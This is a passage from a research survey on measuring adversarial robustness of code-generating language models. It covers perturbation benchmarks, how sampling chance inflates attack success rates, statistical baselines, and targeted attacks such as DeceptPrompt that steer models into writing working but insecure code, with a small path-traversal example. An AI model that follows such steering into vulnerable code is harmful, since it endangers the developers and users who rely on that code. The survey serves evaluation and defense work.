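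Distracting constraints, which Roh and colleagues consider logically irrelevant, raise a similar problem because a programmer may rely on anything the prompt states about the input. They give "input is a palindrome" as an example. If the task is to reverse a string, a program that returns the string unchanged is correct under that constraint, but it would fail the original tests if any of them used a string that isn't a palindrome.

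One solution is to separate the two kinds of edit beforehand. *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation* (2021) distinguishes edits that leave the correct program unchanged, such as removing redundant words, from edits that change it. For example, renaming the variable `a` to `b` in the description changes the correct program from `(strlen a)` to `(strlen b)`. An attack that uses the second kind of edit is a fair test of the model as long as the expected answer is updated to match the new prompt.

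Failed tests are harder to interpret when the edit leaves the prompt's meaning unclear. One of Paul and colleagues' original prompts is "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character", and one of its paraphrases asks for a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character". GloVe ranks "protagonist" as the second-nearest word to "character" because its vector for "character" combines two senses of the word, a letter and a person in a story.

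A model might respond with a program that replaces one name with another throughout a story. This program would behave differently from the original, which replaces single letters, so the search would stop and record a failure. But the program is a reasonable interpretation of the new prompt, and a human programmer might write it too. There is no correct program to compare it with, because it is no longer clear from the sentence what should replace what.

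Paul and colleagues include such paraphrases on purpose, arguing that people make mistakes when they write prompts and that a good tool should cope with them. This is reasonable for a typing error or a wrong preposition, where the intended meaning is obvious, but less convincing for "protagonist", which few people would write by accident when they meant a letter. The second-nearest word to "write" is "read", and swapping it in could reverse the task in a prompt about files.

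Sorting the paraphrases by distance from the original prompt reduces the problem. A good measure of meaning would place the "protagonist" prompt far away, so the search would reach it late, and a failure there would count as a sign of robustness. But if the search sorts by the number of changed words, the prompt is only two words away, as near as a paraphrase that replaces two words with perfect synonyms.

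Even a prompt that looks harmless can be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues give the example of replacing "return the sorted list" with "give back the list in order", which they consider harmless to a human reader. Most readers would probably sort the list, but "in order" could also mean the order the items are already in. A model that followed this less likely reading would return the list unchanged and fail the tests.

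Mastropaolo and colleagues manually checked whether automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning before using them as prompts. Two researchers judged each paraphrase independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. The first two disagreed on 11.9% of the paraphrases from PEGASUS and 16.5% of those from machine translation into French and back. These rates are about as high as the share of Copilot's passing methods that failed when the prompt was paraphrased, so researchers who skipped this check could easily mistake changes in the task for failures of the model.

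## Several perturbations, several samples and chance failures

A model may write a correct program for one rewording of a prompt and a wrong one for the next. Robustness studies therefore often test several altered versions (perturbations) of each prompt, and need a rule for combining the results. Under a strict rule, the model fails the task if it writes even one wrong program. This rule finds more weaknesses, but it also counts more failures that would have happened with the original prompt.

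### ReCode's three measures

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, ReCode, around the strict rule. It has over 30 kinds of edit in four groups: edits to the docstring (the English description of the function), to the function's name, to the syntax of partly written code, and to its format, such as line breaks. They apply each kind of edit at random $s$ times to each prompt and combine the results in three measures. With one program per prompt, Robust Pass is the share of the $N$ tasks that the model solves on all $s$ versions:

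$$RP_s@1 = \frac{\text{tasks solved on every version}}{N}$$

Robust Drop is the fall from the ordinary pass rate, as a share of that rate:

$$RD_s@1 = \frac{\text{Pass@1} - RP_s@1}{\text{Pass@1}}$$

Robust Relative counts changes in both directions:

$$RR_s@1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N}$$

$RC_s^{[-]}$ is the number of tasks that the model solves on the original prompt but fails on at least one version. $RC_s^{[+]}$ is the number of tasks that it fails on the original prompt but solves on at least one version.

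Suppose a model attempts six tasks, each with three altered versions.

| Task | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| F | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The model solves three of the six original prompts, so Pass@1 is 50%. It solves only A and D on every perturbed version, so Robust Pass is 2/6, or 33%, and Robust Drop is (50 − 33)/50, or 33%. Robust Relative is 4/6, or 67%, because the model loses B and C and gains D and E.

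An attack success rate would count only the three tasks that passed originally. Two of those tasks have at least one perturbed version that the model fails, so the rate is 67%, twice the Robust Drop. Robust Drop is lower because the gain on D offsets one of the losses.

Wang and colleagues have the model write $n$ programs for each version of a prompt and number each set from 1 to $n$. They then count the numbers $i$ for which every version's $i$-th program is correct. Robust Pass for $k$ samples is the pass@k formula with this count in place of $c$, the number of programs that pass.

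### What ReCode found in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested nine models from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families, all from 2021 or 2022. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and five versions of each kind of edit. The group scores are stricter still, because a model passed on docstrings only if it solved the task on all five versions of all ten kinds of docstring edit, up to 50 prompts in total.

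The table shows the averages for the nine models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems.

| Part altered | Robust Drop, HumanEval | Robust Drop, MBPP | Robust Relative, HumanEval | Robust Relative, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 60.67% | 75.31% | 19.72% | 36.92% |
| Function name | 41.61% | 46.59% | 12.06% | 21.01% |
| Syntax | 72.58% | 93.40% | 33.88% | 47.86% |
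| Format | 43.30% | 45.73% | 22.70% | 24.60% |

Rare failures can produce these large drops, because a model can lose a task by failing one prompt in 50. The largest CodeGen model solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval tasks with the original docstrings and 21 on every version, a drop of 58%. The drop would have been the same if each altered docstring had independently broken a correct program 1.7% of the time. The true rate could be much higher, since the model may have failed some tasks on most of their versions, and the group score doesn't distinguish those tasks from ones it failed on a single version.

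The same model's Robust Relative score was 35.37%, or 58 tasks. If the 21 tasks it solved on every version were all among the 50 it originally solved, then rewording the docstring made it fail at least one version of 29 tasks it had solved and solve at least one version of 29 tasks it had failed.

Larger models had higher Robust Pass scores, with the average rising from 0.174 for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model to 0.217 for the 16-billion-parameter one. Robust Relative also rose, from 27.90% to 35.91%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that larger models may overfit. A simpler explanation is that the larger model solves more tasks, so perturbations can break more of its correct solutions. The average Robust Drop was almost the same for both models, at 51% for the larger and 50% for the smaller.

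Wang and colleagues also checked whether the edits preserved meaning. Five people rated each of 150 pairs of original and altered prompts, and for 90% of the pairs a majority said the meaning was exactly the same. This is a good result for single prompts but a weaker one for a worst-case score, because if one altered prompt in ten changes the meaning, and these are spread at random, 41% of groups of five contain at least one. Many of the changes are probably slight, but one example asks for a function to "find all words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain", where "chain" has replaced "string".

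### Five out of five or three out of five

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They tested six models on versions of the HumanEval tasks with over 700 tests per task on average. Besides the worst-case rule, which requires a correct program on all five perturbed versions of a task, they used a partial-case rule, which requires only three.

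The table shows the Robust Drop of Magicoder-7B, one of the two strongest models tested, under both rules. A negative drop means the score rose.

| Part altered | Java, 5 of 5 | Java, 3 of 5 | C++, 5 of 5 | C++, 3 of 5 | JavaScript, 5 of 5 | JavaScript, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 33% | 11% | 32% | 11% | 41% | 6% |
| Function name | 19% | 1% | 19% | 1% | 24% | −3% |
| Syntax | 34% | 28% | 26% | 13% | 29% | 19% |
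| Format | 9% | 3% | 17% | −2% | 10% | 1% |

Most of the drop from new function names and formats disappears under the partial-case rule. The choice of rule can also change how the languages rank by robustness. With altered docstrings, JavaScript is the language in which Magicoder-7B looks least robust under the worst-case rule and most robust under the partial-case rule.

These worst-case figures aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because the group scores combine the kinds of edit differently. Rabbi and colleagues' group scores match the average over the kinds of edit in the group, whereas Wang and colleagues require the model to pass all of them. The difference is large for syntax edits. On Java, Magicoder-7B solved between 64% and 70% of the tasks on all five versions for five of the six kinds of syntax edit, but only 4% when the edit inserted dead code. The average is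 57%, and the group score under Wang and colleagues' rule could be no higher than 4%.

Some of the dead-code prompts may also have been impossible to complete. The inserted code can be a loop that never runs, and a Java compiler rejects a loop that begins `while (false)`. This can't be the whole explanation, because JavaScript accepts such loops and Magicoder-7B still solved only 9% of the JavaScript tasks. But under ReCode's rule, one faulty kind of edit would be enough to ruin the whole group's score.

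### How chance lowers a worst-case score

A model that samples its output can fail on an altered prompt for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Suppose it passes each run with probability 0.95 whatever the wording, and that the runs are independent. The probability that five runs all pass is $0.95^5$, or 77%. Compared with the single-run rate of 95%, this is a Robust Drop of about 19%, although the edits had no effect. In general, if each run passes with probability $q$, the expected drop is

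$$\frac{q - q^s}{q} = 1 - q^{s-1}.$$

With ten versions instead of five, the drop at $q = 0.95$ is 37%.

The next table compares the two rules when wording has no effect and every task has the same pass probability.

| Pass probability per run | Passes 5 of 5 | Robust Drop, 5 of 5 | Passes at least 3 of 5 | Robust Drop, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 19% | 99.9% | −5% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 59% | 94% | −18% |
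| 0.60 | 8% | 87% | 68% | −14% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 94% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 99% | 16% | 46% |

The partial-case rule has the opposite fault for tasks that the model usually solves, because it can make the model's score seem to improve. A model that succeeds in 80% of single runs will succeed in a majority of five runs 94% of the time. Rabbi and colleagues saw slight improvements and suggest that changing the prompt might help the model. The improvements could also be due to chance, because they compared a majority of five runs with a single run.

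Robust Relative is even more sensitive to chance, since it counts changes in both directions. At $q = 0.95$ and five versions, about 21% of tasks would pass originally and then fail at least once, and 5% would fail originally and then pass at least once. The score would be 26% even if wording had no effect. Wang and colleagues found that Robust Relative rises when the model gets more attempts per prompt, while Robust Drop stays about the same. They attribute the rise to the larger number of samples that could change the result. They used only one altered version per prompt in this test, so chance didn't inflate Robust Drop.

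The effect of chance depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If 95 tasks in 100 always pass and the other five always fail, the pass rate is again 95%, but the five runs agree on every task and the drop is zero. Real models are somewhere in between. They solve some tasks nearly every time, some almost never, and others only some of the time.

### Longer searches find more chance failures

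An attack that searches for a damaging edit has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of failing after a harmless edit. If the attack tries $m$ such edits and the failures are independent, it finds at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.98^m$.

| Edits tried | Probability of at least one chance failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 14 | 25% |
| 50 | 64% |
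| 100 | 87% |

Paul and colleagues' search for the nearest failing paraphrase took about 14 queries per task. At this failure rate, a quarter of their tasks would have produced a "nearest failure" even if no paraphrase had done any harm. By chance alone, an attack with a budget of 100 edits would succeed on 87% of tasks, and one with a budget of ten would succeed on 18%.

The number of tasks with a chance failure also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An average failure rate of 2% could mean that a tenth of the tasks fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail. A search over 100 edits would then find a chance failure in 10% of the tasks, instead of the 87% expected if every task had a 2% failure rate and the runs were independent. The average alone doesn't show which case applies, so researchers have to run each original prompt many times.

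### Variation between runs of the same prompt

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each token. At a temperature of zero, decoding is greedy and the output should be the same every time. Hosted models can still vary at zero, because a server that processes many requests together may round its calculations slightly differently on each run. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the program may then differ too.

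Wang and colleagues chose greedy decoding to remove this variation. Rabbi and colleagues describe their method as greedy in one place but give a temperature of 0.2 in another. The temperature of 0.2 is probably right, because they note that a non-zero temperature produced different programs even when the altered prompts were identical.

Identical prompts were common in Rabbi and colleagues' study. An edit such as adding an empty line after the docstring can be made in only one way, so its five versions are five runs of the same prompt. They write that such duplicates don't affect their results. But if the model samples its output, the worst-case rule measures how consistent the model is on one prompt, as well as any effect of the edit.

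The empty-line edit gives a rough idea of how large the effect of chance could be. It lowered Magicoder-7B's worst-case score by 6% in Java, 16% in C++ and 5% in JavaScript. An empty line shouldn't matter to a programmer, but it could still affect a model, so these figures are best read as an upper limit on the effect of chance for these prompts. They are about as large as the drops for format edits in general (9%, 17% and 10%). Nearly all of Magicoder-7B's apparent weakness to format edits could therefore be chance, which would also explain why it almost disappears under the partial-case rule.

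The docstring drops of 32% to 41% are harder to explain this way. But the comparison isn't exact, because the format prompts include half the solution and the docstring prompts don't. Magicoder-7B solved 86% of the Java tasks with half the solution and 63% without it, and its results on the harder prompts may vary more between runs.

### A system that retries after errors

Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, did run the unaltered input many times. They studied a system that uses a language model to translate C code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The system handles each file as follows:

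1. The language model translates the C code.
2. A compiler and a style checker examine the Rust code.
3. If it passes, a fuzzer runs both programs on many generated inputs and looks for a difference in behavior.
4. If any check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

The translation counts as a success if the fuzzer finds no difference before its time limit. The test set has 50 C files, 30 of them unpublished code from the car industry that the models had probably not seen in training.

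With GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.7, pass@5 on unaltered code was 0.69 when the system had one attempt per run, 0.78 with two attempts and 0.79 with five. An attack on such a system could count as successful if the first translation is wrong, if the final translation is wrong, or if five final translations in a row are wrong. Retries remove many chance failures. If an attempt fails by chance 5% of the time and the retry is independent, both fail only 0.25% of the time. A failure caused by the altered code is more likely to recur.

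Weiss and colleagues made 51 kinds of change to the C code, including typing errors in comments, new names, dead code and rewritten conditions. They compared the results with 20 runs on the unaltered code. On average the changes barely affected pass@5, which stayed about the same when the system could retry and fell by only 0.01 when it couldn't. The main exception was having a language model move blocks of code into separate functions, which noticeably lowered the success rate.

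The results look different when one takes the worst or best instead of the average. Weiss and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 20 kinds of change, took the lowest, mean and highest pass@5 for the files in each set, and found a wide gap between the lowest and highest. They argue that the worst case matters when nobody can check the output, but that a system with an automatic check can try several variants and keep one that works. They say this can improve pass@5 by up to 9% over unaltered code.

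Some of this gap must be chance, since the lowest of 20 varying scores will be below the average even if all 20 come from the same code. Weiss and colleagues don't report the lowest and highest scores for repeated runs of the unaltered code, so readers can't separate the effect of the changes from that of extra runs. Extra runs alone clearly help, since GPT-4o mini's success rate on unaltered code was still rising after 20 runs.

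A few runs also failed for reasons unrelated to the translation. Problems with the fuzzer, the translation system or the connection to the model affected 2.5% of runs on unaltered code and 3.3% to 3.9% on altered code. In several runs, a content filter at OpenAI rejected the request because of something in the altered code. A study that attributes every failed run to the attack will include these errors in the attack's success rate.

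Weiss and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, but report only how much these gained from retries. The perturbation results are for GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

### Robust training and more consistent output

In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ReCode to test whether training can make models more robust. They trained three CodeGen models on ordinary code and altered copies of it. They excluded inserted typing errors and dead code from the training objective so that the models would learn to cope with them without learning to write them. They also trained the models to make similar predictions for the original and altered code.

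Some edits should change the output. If an edit renames the loop variable in a half-written function, the continuation has to use the new name. Zhang and colleagues score the finished function by tests, so using the new name does not count as a failure.

Training on ordinary code raised the average Robust Pass from 9.9% for the original CodeGen models to 14.79%. Robust training, which used the same code plus altered copies, raised it to 21.74%. The drop caused by syntax edits was 95.02% after ordinary training and 54.95% after robust training.

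Zhang and colleagues used ten versions per edit and five programs per prompt. Greedy decoding would give five identical programs, so they must have sampled, and their scores include chance variation. Training can then raise Robust Pass just by making the model more consistent. Suppose two models each succeed in half of all runs. The first has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run, so it passes all ten runs on about 0.1% of tasks. The second always solves the same half of the tasks, so it scores 50%.

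Consistency alone probably doesn't explain the improvement on syntax. Before robust training, the largest model lost 35% of its score when the edits changed the format and 95% when they changed the syntax. Both tests start from the same half-finished functions and use the same number of versions, so chance should affect them about equally and can account for a loss of at most 35% on either. After robust training, the losses fell to 16% for format and 48% for syntax.

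### Rerun baselines, fresh samples and paired tests

A rerun baseline measures how often an attack would succeed by chance. For each eligible input, researchers run the original prompt as many times as the attack queried the model with altered ones, and apply the same success criterion. Suppose an attack with 100 queries per task succeeds on 90% of tasks, and 100 reruns of the original prompt "succeed" on 87%. The model would look extremely fragile from the 90% alone, but the edits have added very little.

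The same correction works for Robust Drop. Instead of comparing the altered prompts with a single run, one can compare them with the share of tasks that the model solves in all of $s$ runs of the original prompt:

$$\text{corrected drop} = \frac{\text{Rerun Pass}_s - RP_s@1}{\text{Rerun Pass}_s}$$

If each run passes with probability 0.95 whatever the wording, both rates are 77% and the corrected drop is zero. The baseline at most doubles the number of runs, which is manageable when $s$ is 5. For an attack with hundreds of queries per task, researchers could run the baseline on a random sample of tasks.

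Fresh resampling takes less compute for such attacks. The researchers rerun each altered prompt that the attack reported as a success, say 20 times, alongside 20 new runs of the original. If an edit succeeded only by chance, the model will fail at its usual rate of 2%, so it will almost never fail in more than half of the new runs. With an edit that really makes it fail 60% of the time, the model will keep failing at about that rate. The new runs have to be separate from the search, since the search chose the prompt because the model had failed on it.

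The original prompts also need repeated runs. If one correct program is enough to make a task eligible, tasks that the model solves only half the time will often qualify, and about half of these will fail on the next run even if the prompt is unchanged.

A paired test then checks whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. Both conditions use the same tasks, so only the tasks with different results matter. In McNemar's test, $b$ is the number of tasks that pass under the first condition and fail under the second, and $c$ is the number that fail under the first and pass under the second. If the two conditions are equally hard, each of these $b + c$ tasks is equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$.

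In the Copilot experiment, 14 methods passed only with the original description and 24 only with the paraphrase. With 38 fair coin tosses, a split at least this uneven happens about 14% of the time, so the result isn't good evidence that paraphrasing made the results better or worse overall. Wording may still affect individual methods. Testing that would require comparing the 38 changes with the number of changes between two runs of the original description.

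An attack that searches should be compared with the rerun baseline. Suppose the attack breaks 30 tasks that the reruns don't, and the reruns break 10 that the attack doesn't. If the edits had no effect, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.2%, so the edits very likely matter. A split of 22 to 18 could easily be chance.

The two studies that report significance tests use them for other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues use paired tests to compare training methods. Their method did significantly better than simple training on altered code in six of 12 comparisons and significantly worse in one. Rabbi and colleagues report Fisher's exact test for their four older models, and 31 of the 48 p-values are below 0.05. The test treats the two groups as unrelated, although both contain the same tasks. It also seems to compare a single run of the original prompt with the worst of five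 altered ones, so a significant result could come from the extra runs.

With greedy decoding on a local machine, a rerun gives the same program, so the baseline rate of chance failures is zero. A search can still succeed by chance, because any small change to the prompt may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Harmless edits, such as adding empty lines, can then replace reruns as the baseline. If 50 changes to the spacing break as many programs as 50 paraphrases do, the model is fragile, but the study has no evidence that the paraphrases' wording caused the failures.

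## Success as insecure code or another chosen output

The targeted attacks of Yefet and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong label. For free-form output, the target can be any property that the attacker chooses in advance, such as a given word in a summary or a given weakness in a program. If $T(y)$ is 1 when output $y$ has the property and 0 when it doesn't, an attack on the victim model $F$ succeeds when

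$$T(F(x)) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad T(F(x_{adv})) = 1.$$

Suppose an attacker wants the word "sorted" in the summary of a function that finds the largest value in any list, and the model writes "returns the largest value in the sorted list". The attacker has achieved this goal, and a developer may now believe that the function needs a sorted list. But the summary has a BLEU-4 score of 71 against the reference "returns the largest value in the list", so the attack fails under the zero rule. Searching for the word is also unreliable, because "returns the largest value in a list that need not be sorted" contains it and is true. Success should instead depend on whether the summary makes the false claim, which someone has to judge.

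### Why failed tests can point the wrong way

For code, the chosen property is usually a security weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of weakness types. The attacker normally wants the program to work, so that a developer accepts it. If the altered prompt produces a program that contains the weakness and passes every test, the attacker has succeeded, even though a criterion based on failed tests would count the attack as a failure. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark for security and function, points out that two programs with the same outputs on normal inputs can behave differently on hostile ones.

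Suppose the task is to return the text of a note from the folder `notes`:

```python
def read_note(name):
    return open("notes/" + name).read()
```

This works for every note. But the name `../passwords.txt` points outside the folder, so the function returns a file that the user shouldn't see. A secure version would first check that the file is inside the folder.

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts programs into four classes by whether they work and whether they are secure. The table shows one program from each class and whether an attack that produced it would count as a success, assuming the model's earlier program was secure and functional. The static analyzer, which searches code for insecure patterns without running it, mistakenly flags the first program because it doesn't recognize that program's handwritten check. The exploit test runs each program on `../passwords.txt`.

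| Program after the attack | Fails an ordinary test | Analyzer flags it | Exploit succeeds | Insecure yet functional | No longer both secure and functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the folder, returns the note | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Returns any file, no check | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always returns an empty text | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Returns the first line of any file, no check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

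Only the second program gives the attacker working insecure code, and ordinary tests don't detect it. Those tests do count the third program as a successful attack, though it is useless but harmless. The last rule counts any loss, so it is more useful to someone assessing a model's reliability than to someone who wants a particular weakness in the code.

### Analyzers and exploit tests

Static analyzers are fast, but they miss some insecure code and flag some secure code. Peng and colleagues show a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, that catches two insecure ways of checking a web address, misses two slightly different ones and flags a secure one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study of Copilot's code found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples with CodeQL and in 73.84% by manual inspection. *Position* (Tessa,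 Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that loads a login token in a way that lets an attacker run any code. CodeQL reported nothing, while Bandit, an analyzer for Python, and the language model GPT-4o flagged it.

An exploit test runs the program on a hostile input and checks for harm such as a leaked file, an illegal memory access or a run that takes too long. Each of the 119 tasks in CWEval comes with a secure program that passes all its tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests. These two programs show that the task has a secure solution and that the exploit test can distinguish it from the insecure one. Passing an exploit test proves only that a program resists the attacks in that test.

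### Security with and without function

A model can also score well on security by writing code that does nothing. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, therefore propose two measures that include function. With one program per prompt, they are

$$\text{secure-pass@}1 = \frac{\text{secure and correct programs}}{\text{all programs}}, \qquad \text{secure@}1_{\text{pass}} = \frac{\text{secure and correct programs}}{\text{correct programs}}.$$

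The older security rate is the number of secure programs divided by the number of unique programs that compile, whether or not they are correct. Fu and colleagues applied it to SVEN, a defense that adds a learned prefix to a model's input to steer it toward secure code. SVEN's security rate was 71.91%, about 18 points higher than that of the same model without the defense, but its secure-pass@1 was 29.14%, only 3 points higher.

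SafeCoder, a defense that trains the model further on secure code, did worse in Peng and colleagues' tests. The share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that were both functional and secure fell from 13.76% to 7.37%. Among functional programs, the secure share rose from 45% to 48%, but SafeCoder halved the number of functional programs. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses joint success as its main measure for this reason, and also reports functionality and security separately so that readers can see any trade-off.

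### DeceptPrompt

Wu, Liu and Xiao (2023), in *DeceptPrompt*, count an attack as successful only if the generated code contains the target weakness and does what the prompt asks. Each of their 40 tasks has one target weakness, and the tasks cover 25 types. After the search for an altered prompt ends, they generate five more programs from that prompt. The attack succeeds if at least one program meets both conditions. For comparison, they generate five programs from each plain prompt and check them for the weakness.

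| Victim model | Plain prompt | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| StarChat-15B | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 4 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| WizardCoder-3B | 9 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Wu and colleagues write that the attack raises the success rate by 50% on average. By these counts, the average rate after the attack is 49%, and the average rise is 39 percentage points. CodeLlama started at 0 because they kept only tasks on which it had written no vulnerable code in five tries. The average rise for the other three models is 31 points.

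Using new runs for the final check is a strength, but requiring only one success in five runs is lenient. If every task had the same chance of success, CodeLlama's 62.5% would mean that only 18% of single runs succeeded.

The weakest part is the check that the generated code works. Wu and colleagues identify weaknesses with text patterns and manual inspection, but they describe no unit tests. They report wrong functionality in only two of the 40 cases for each WizardCoder model and in none for the other two models. Yet one of their examples of a successful attack is a C function that wouldn't compile, because it contains `arr.length` and Python-style colons. The criterion fits the attacker's aim, but some of the programs counted as successes probably don't meet it.

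*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) measures insecurity and function on different tasks. It uses CodeQL to detect insecure code on security-critical tasks and unit tests to check function on ordinary ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the attack raised the rate of insecure code from 22% to 73% with almost no loss of function on the ordinary tasks. The rise in insecurity is well supported, because Jenko and colleagues checked CodeQL's verdicts by hand and found 98% of them accurate. The ordinary tasks test whether the coding tool still seems normal in everyday use, as the attacker wants, but the results don't establish that the insecure programs themselves work.

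### Insecure code without an attack

Models often write working but insecure code with no attacker involved, so a targeted attack needs a rerun baseline too. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models on CWEval with plain prompts. Among the newest flagship models, the share of single attempts that produced working but insecure code ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. CWEval contains only security-critical tasks, so the share in everyday programming is probably lower.

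Under a one-in-five rule like the one in *DeceptPrompt*, these rates could produce a "success" on up to 50% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The real percentages would be lower, because the risk is concentrated in certain tasks. Log injection, for example, happens when a program copies outside text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Nearly all the working programs that each model wrote for log injection tasks were insecure, so an attack could add almost no insecure programs.

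### The January 2026 audit

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) used altered prompts to test SVEN, SafeCoder and a third defense, PromSec, which repeatedly revises the prompt until an analyzer finds no weakness in the code. SVEN ran on CodeGen models, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

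The joint evaluation uses 67 Python completion tasks with ten samples each, so each method is expected to produce 670 programs. PromSec produces only one program per prompt, so its percentages are based on fewer programs. The unit tests check function and security together. This part of the audit uses two prompt alterations: StudentStyle, which makes the prompt informal, and InverseComment, which reverses its security advice. A model that writes insecure code under InverseComment may therefore be following the prompt.

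All figures in the table are percentages of the expected programs.

| Method | Prompt | Programs produced | No CodeQL warning | Non-functional | Passes the unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Original | 79.4 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 5.8 |
| SVEN | InverseComment | 63.0 | 61.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| SVEN | StudentStyle | 55.5 | 49.6 | 32.1 | 2.1 |
| SafeCoder | Original | 73.4 | 64.8 | 37.0 | 3.0 |
| SafeCoder | InverseComment | 77.8 | 71.8 | 41.2 | 2.8 |
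| SafeCoder | StudentStyle | 45.7 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| PromSec | Original | 100 | 98.5 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| PromSec | InverseComment | 100 | 99.4 | 70.8 | 3.1 |
| PromSec | StudentStyle | 100 | 99.6 | 76.0 | 4.8 |

The criterion changes the result most for PromSec. Both attacks failed by CodeQL's measure, since the share of programs without a warning rose slightly. But the unit tests showed that the attacks removed most of the programs that were both secure and functional. One of PromSec's programs for the original prompts has a function that treats a web request as a dictionary and crashes on the first call, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the program secure.

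Tessa and colleagues write that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs are non-functional, but these figures are shares of all expected outputs. By a rough calculation from the table, the non-functional share of programs that CodeQL passed with the original prompts was between 44% and 57% for SafeCoder, between 50% and 69% for SVEN, and about 60% for PromSec.

Their strictest rule requires a program to pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. They report that 7.0% of SVEN's programs, 10.2% of SafeCoder's and 15.5% of PromSec's met it with the original prompts. These figures can't be right, because fewer programs passed the unit tests alone. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they match GPT-4o's verdicts to within 0.1 percentage points under all three kinds of prompt, so the calculation probably left out the unit tests. The headline claim that joint success falls to between 3% and 17% under attack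 has the same problem. Given the unit test results, joint success under attack is at most 1.3% to 4.8%.

The tests may also have contributed to those low rates. One prompt requires the model to load a login token with Python's `cPickle`, but the test supplies the token as JSON instead, so a program that follows the prompt fails.

Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. SafeCoder's fall from 3.0% to 2.8% is a difference of about one program out of 670. SVEN's fall from 5.8% to 1.3% is from about 39 programs to nine, but with ten samples per task, the 39 could come from as few as four tasks. The audit used one random seed and did not rerun the original prompts with others, so it has no estimate of how much the rates vary by chance.

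### Refusals and empty outputs

Tessa and colleagues keep refusals and empty outputs in the denominator, so a model can't improve its score by answering only the easy prompts. This matters most for SafeCoder, which produced far fewer programs for StudentStyle prompts than for the originals.

| SafeCoder's programs | Original | StudentStyle |
|---|---|---|
| No CodeQL warning, share of expected programs | 64.8% | 37.3% |
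| No CodeQL warning, share of programs produced | 88% | 82% |
| CodeQL warning, share of expected programs | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| CodeQL warning, share of programs produced | 12% | 18% |

As a share of expected programs, the security rate fell by 27.5 points and the number of programs produced fell by 27.7 points, so nearly all of the apparent loss of security comes from missing code.

Whether a missing program counts as a successful attack depends on the aim. A developer who gets an empty answer has no secure, working program, so an empty answer should lower the joint rate. An attacker who wants a vulnerability gains nothing from a refusal. By that measure, StudentStyle failed against SafeCoder, because CodeQL flagged about as many programs as before. If the missing programs were dropped from the denominator, the flagged share would rise from 12% to 18%, and the attack would wrongly seem to have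 made SafeCoder write more insecure code.

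## Why success rates from different studies disagree

Two studies can report different success rates even if they use the same attack, victim model and success criterion. For example, Du and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both tested CodeBERT and CodeGPT with ALERT, a renaming attack introduced in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022). Both teams used the zero rule for summaries and counted changed labels for clone detection.

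| Task | Victim model | ALERT's success rate, Du and colleagues | ALERT's success rate, Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | CodeBERT | 48.58% | 62.50% |
| Summarization | CodeGPT | 23.50% | 39.91% |
| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 6.59% | 12.49% |

The two teams also found different attacks to be stronger. BeamAttack beat ALERT in all 18 combinations of model, task and dataset that Du and colleagues tried. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, ALERT beat BeamAttack on summarization and also on clone detection, where ALERT averaged 17.85% and BeamAttack 14.16%.

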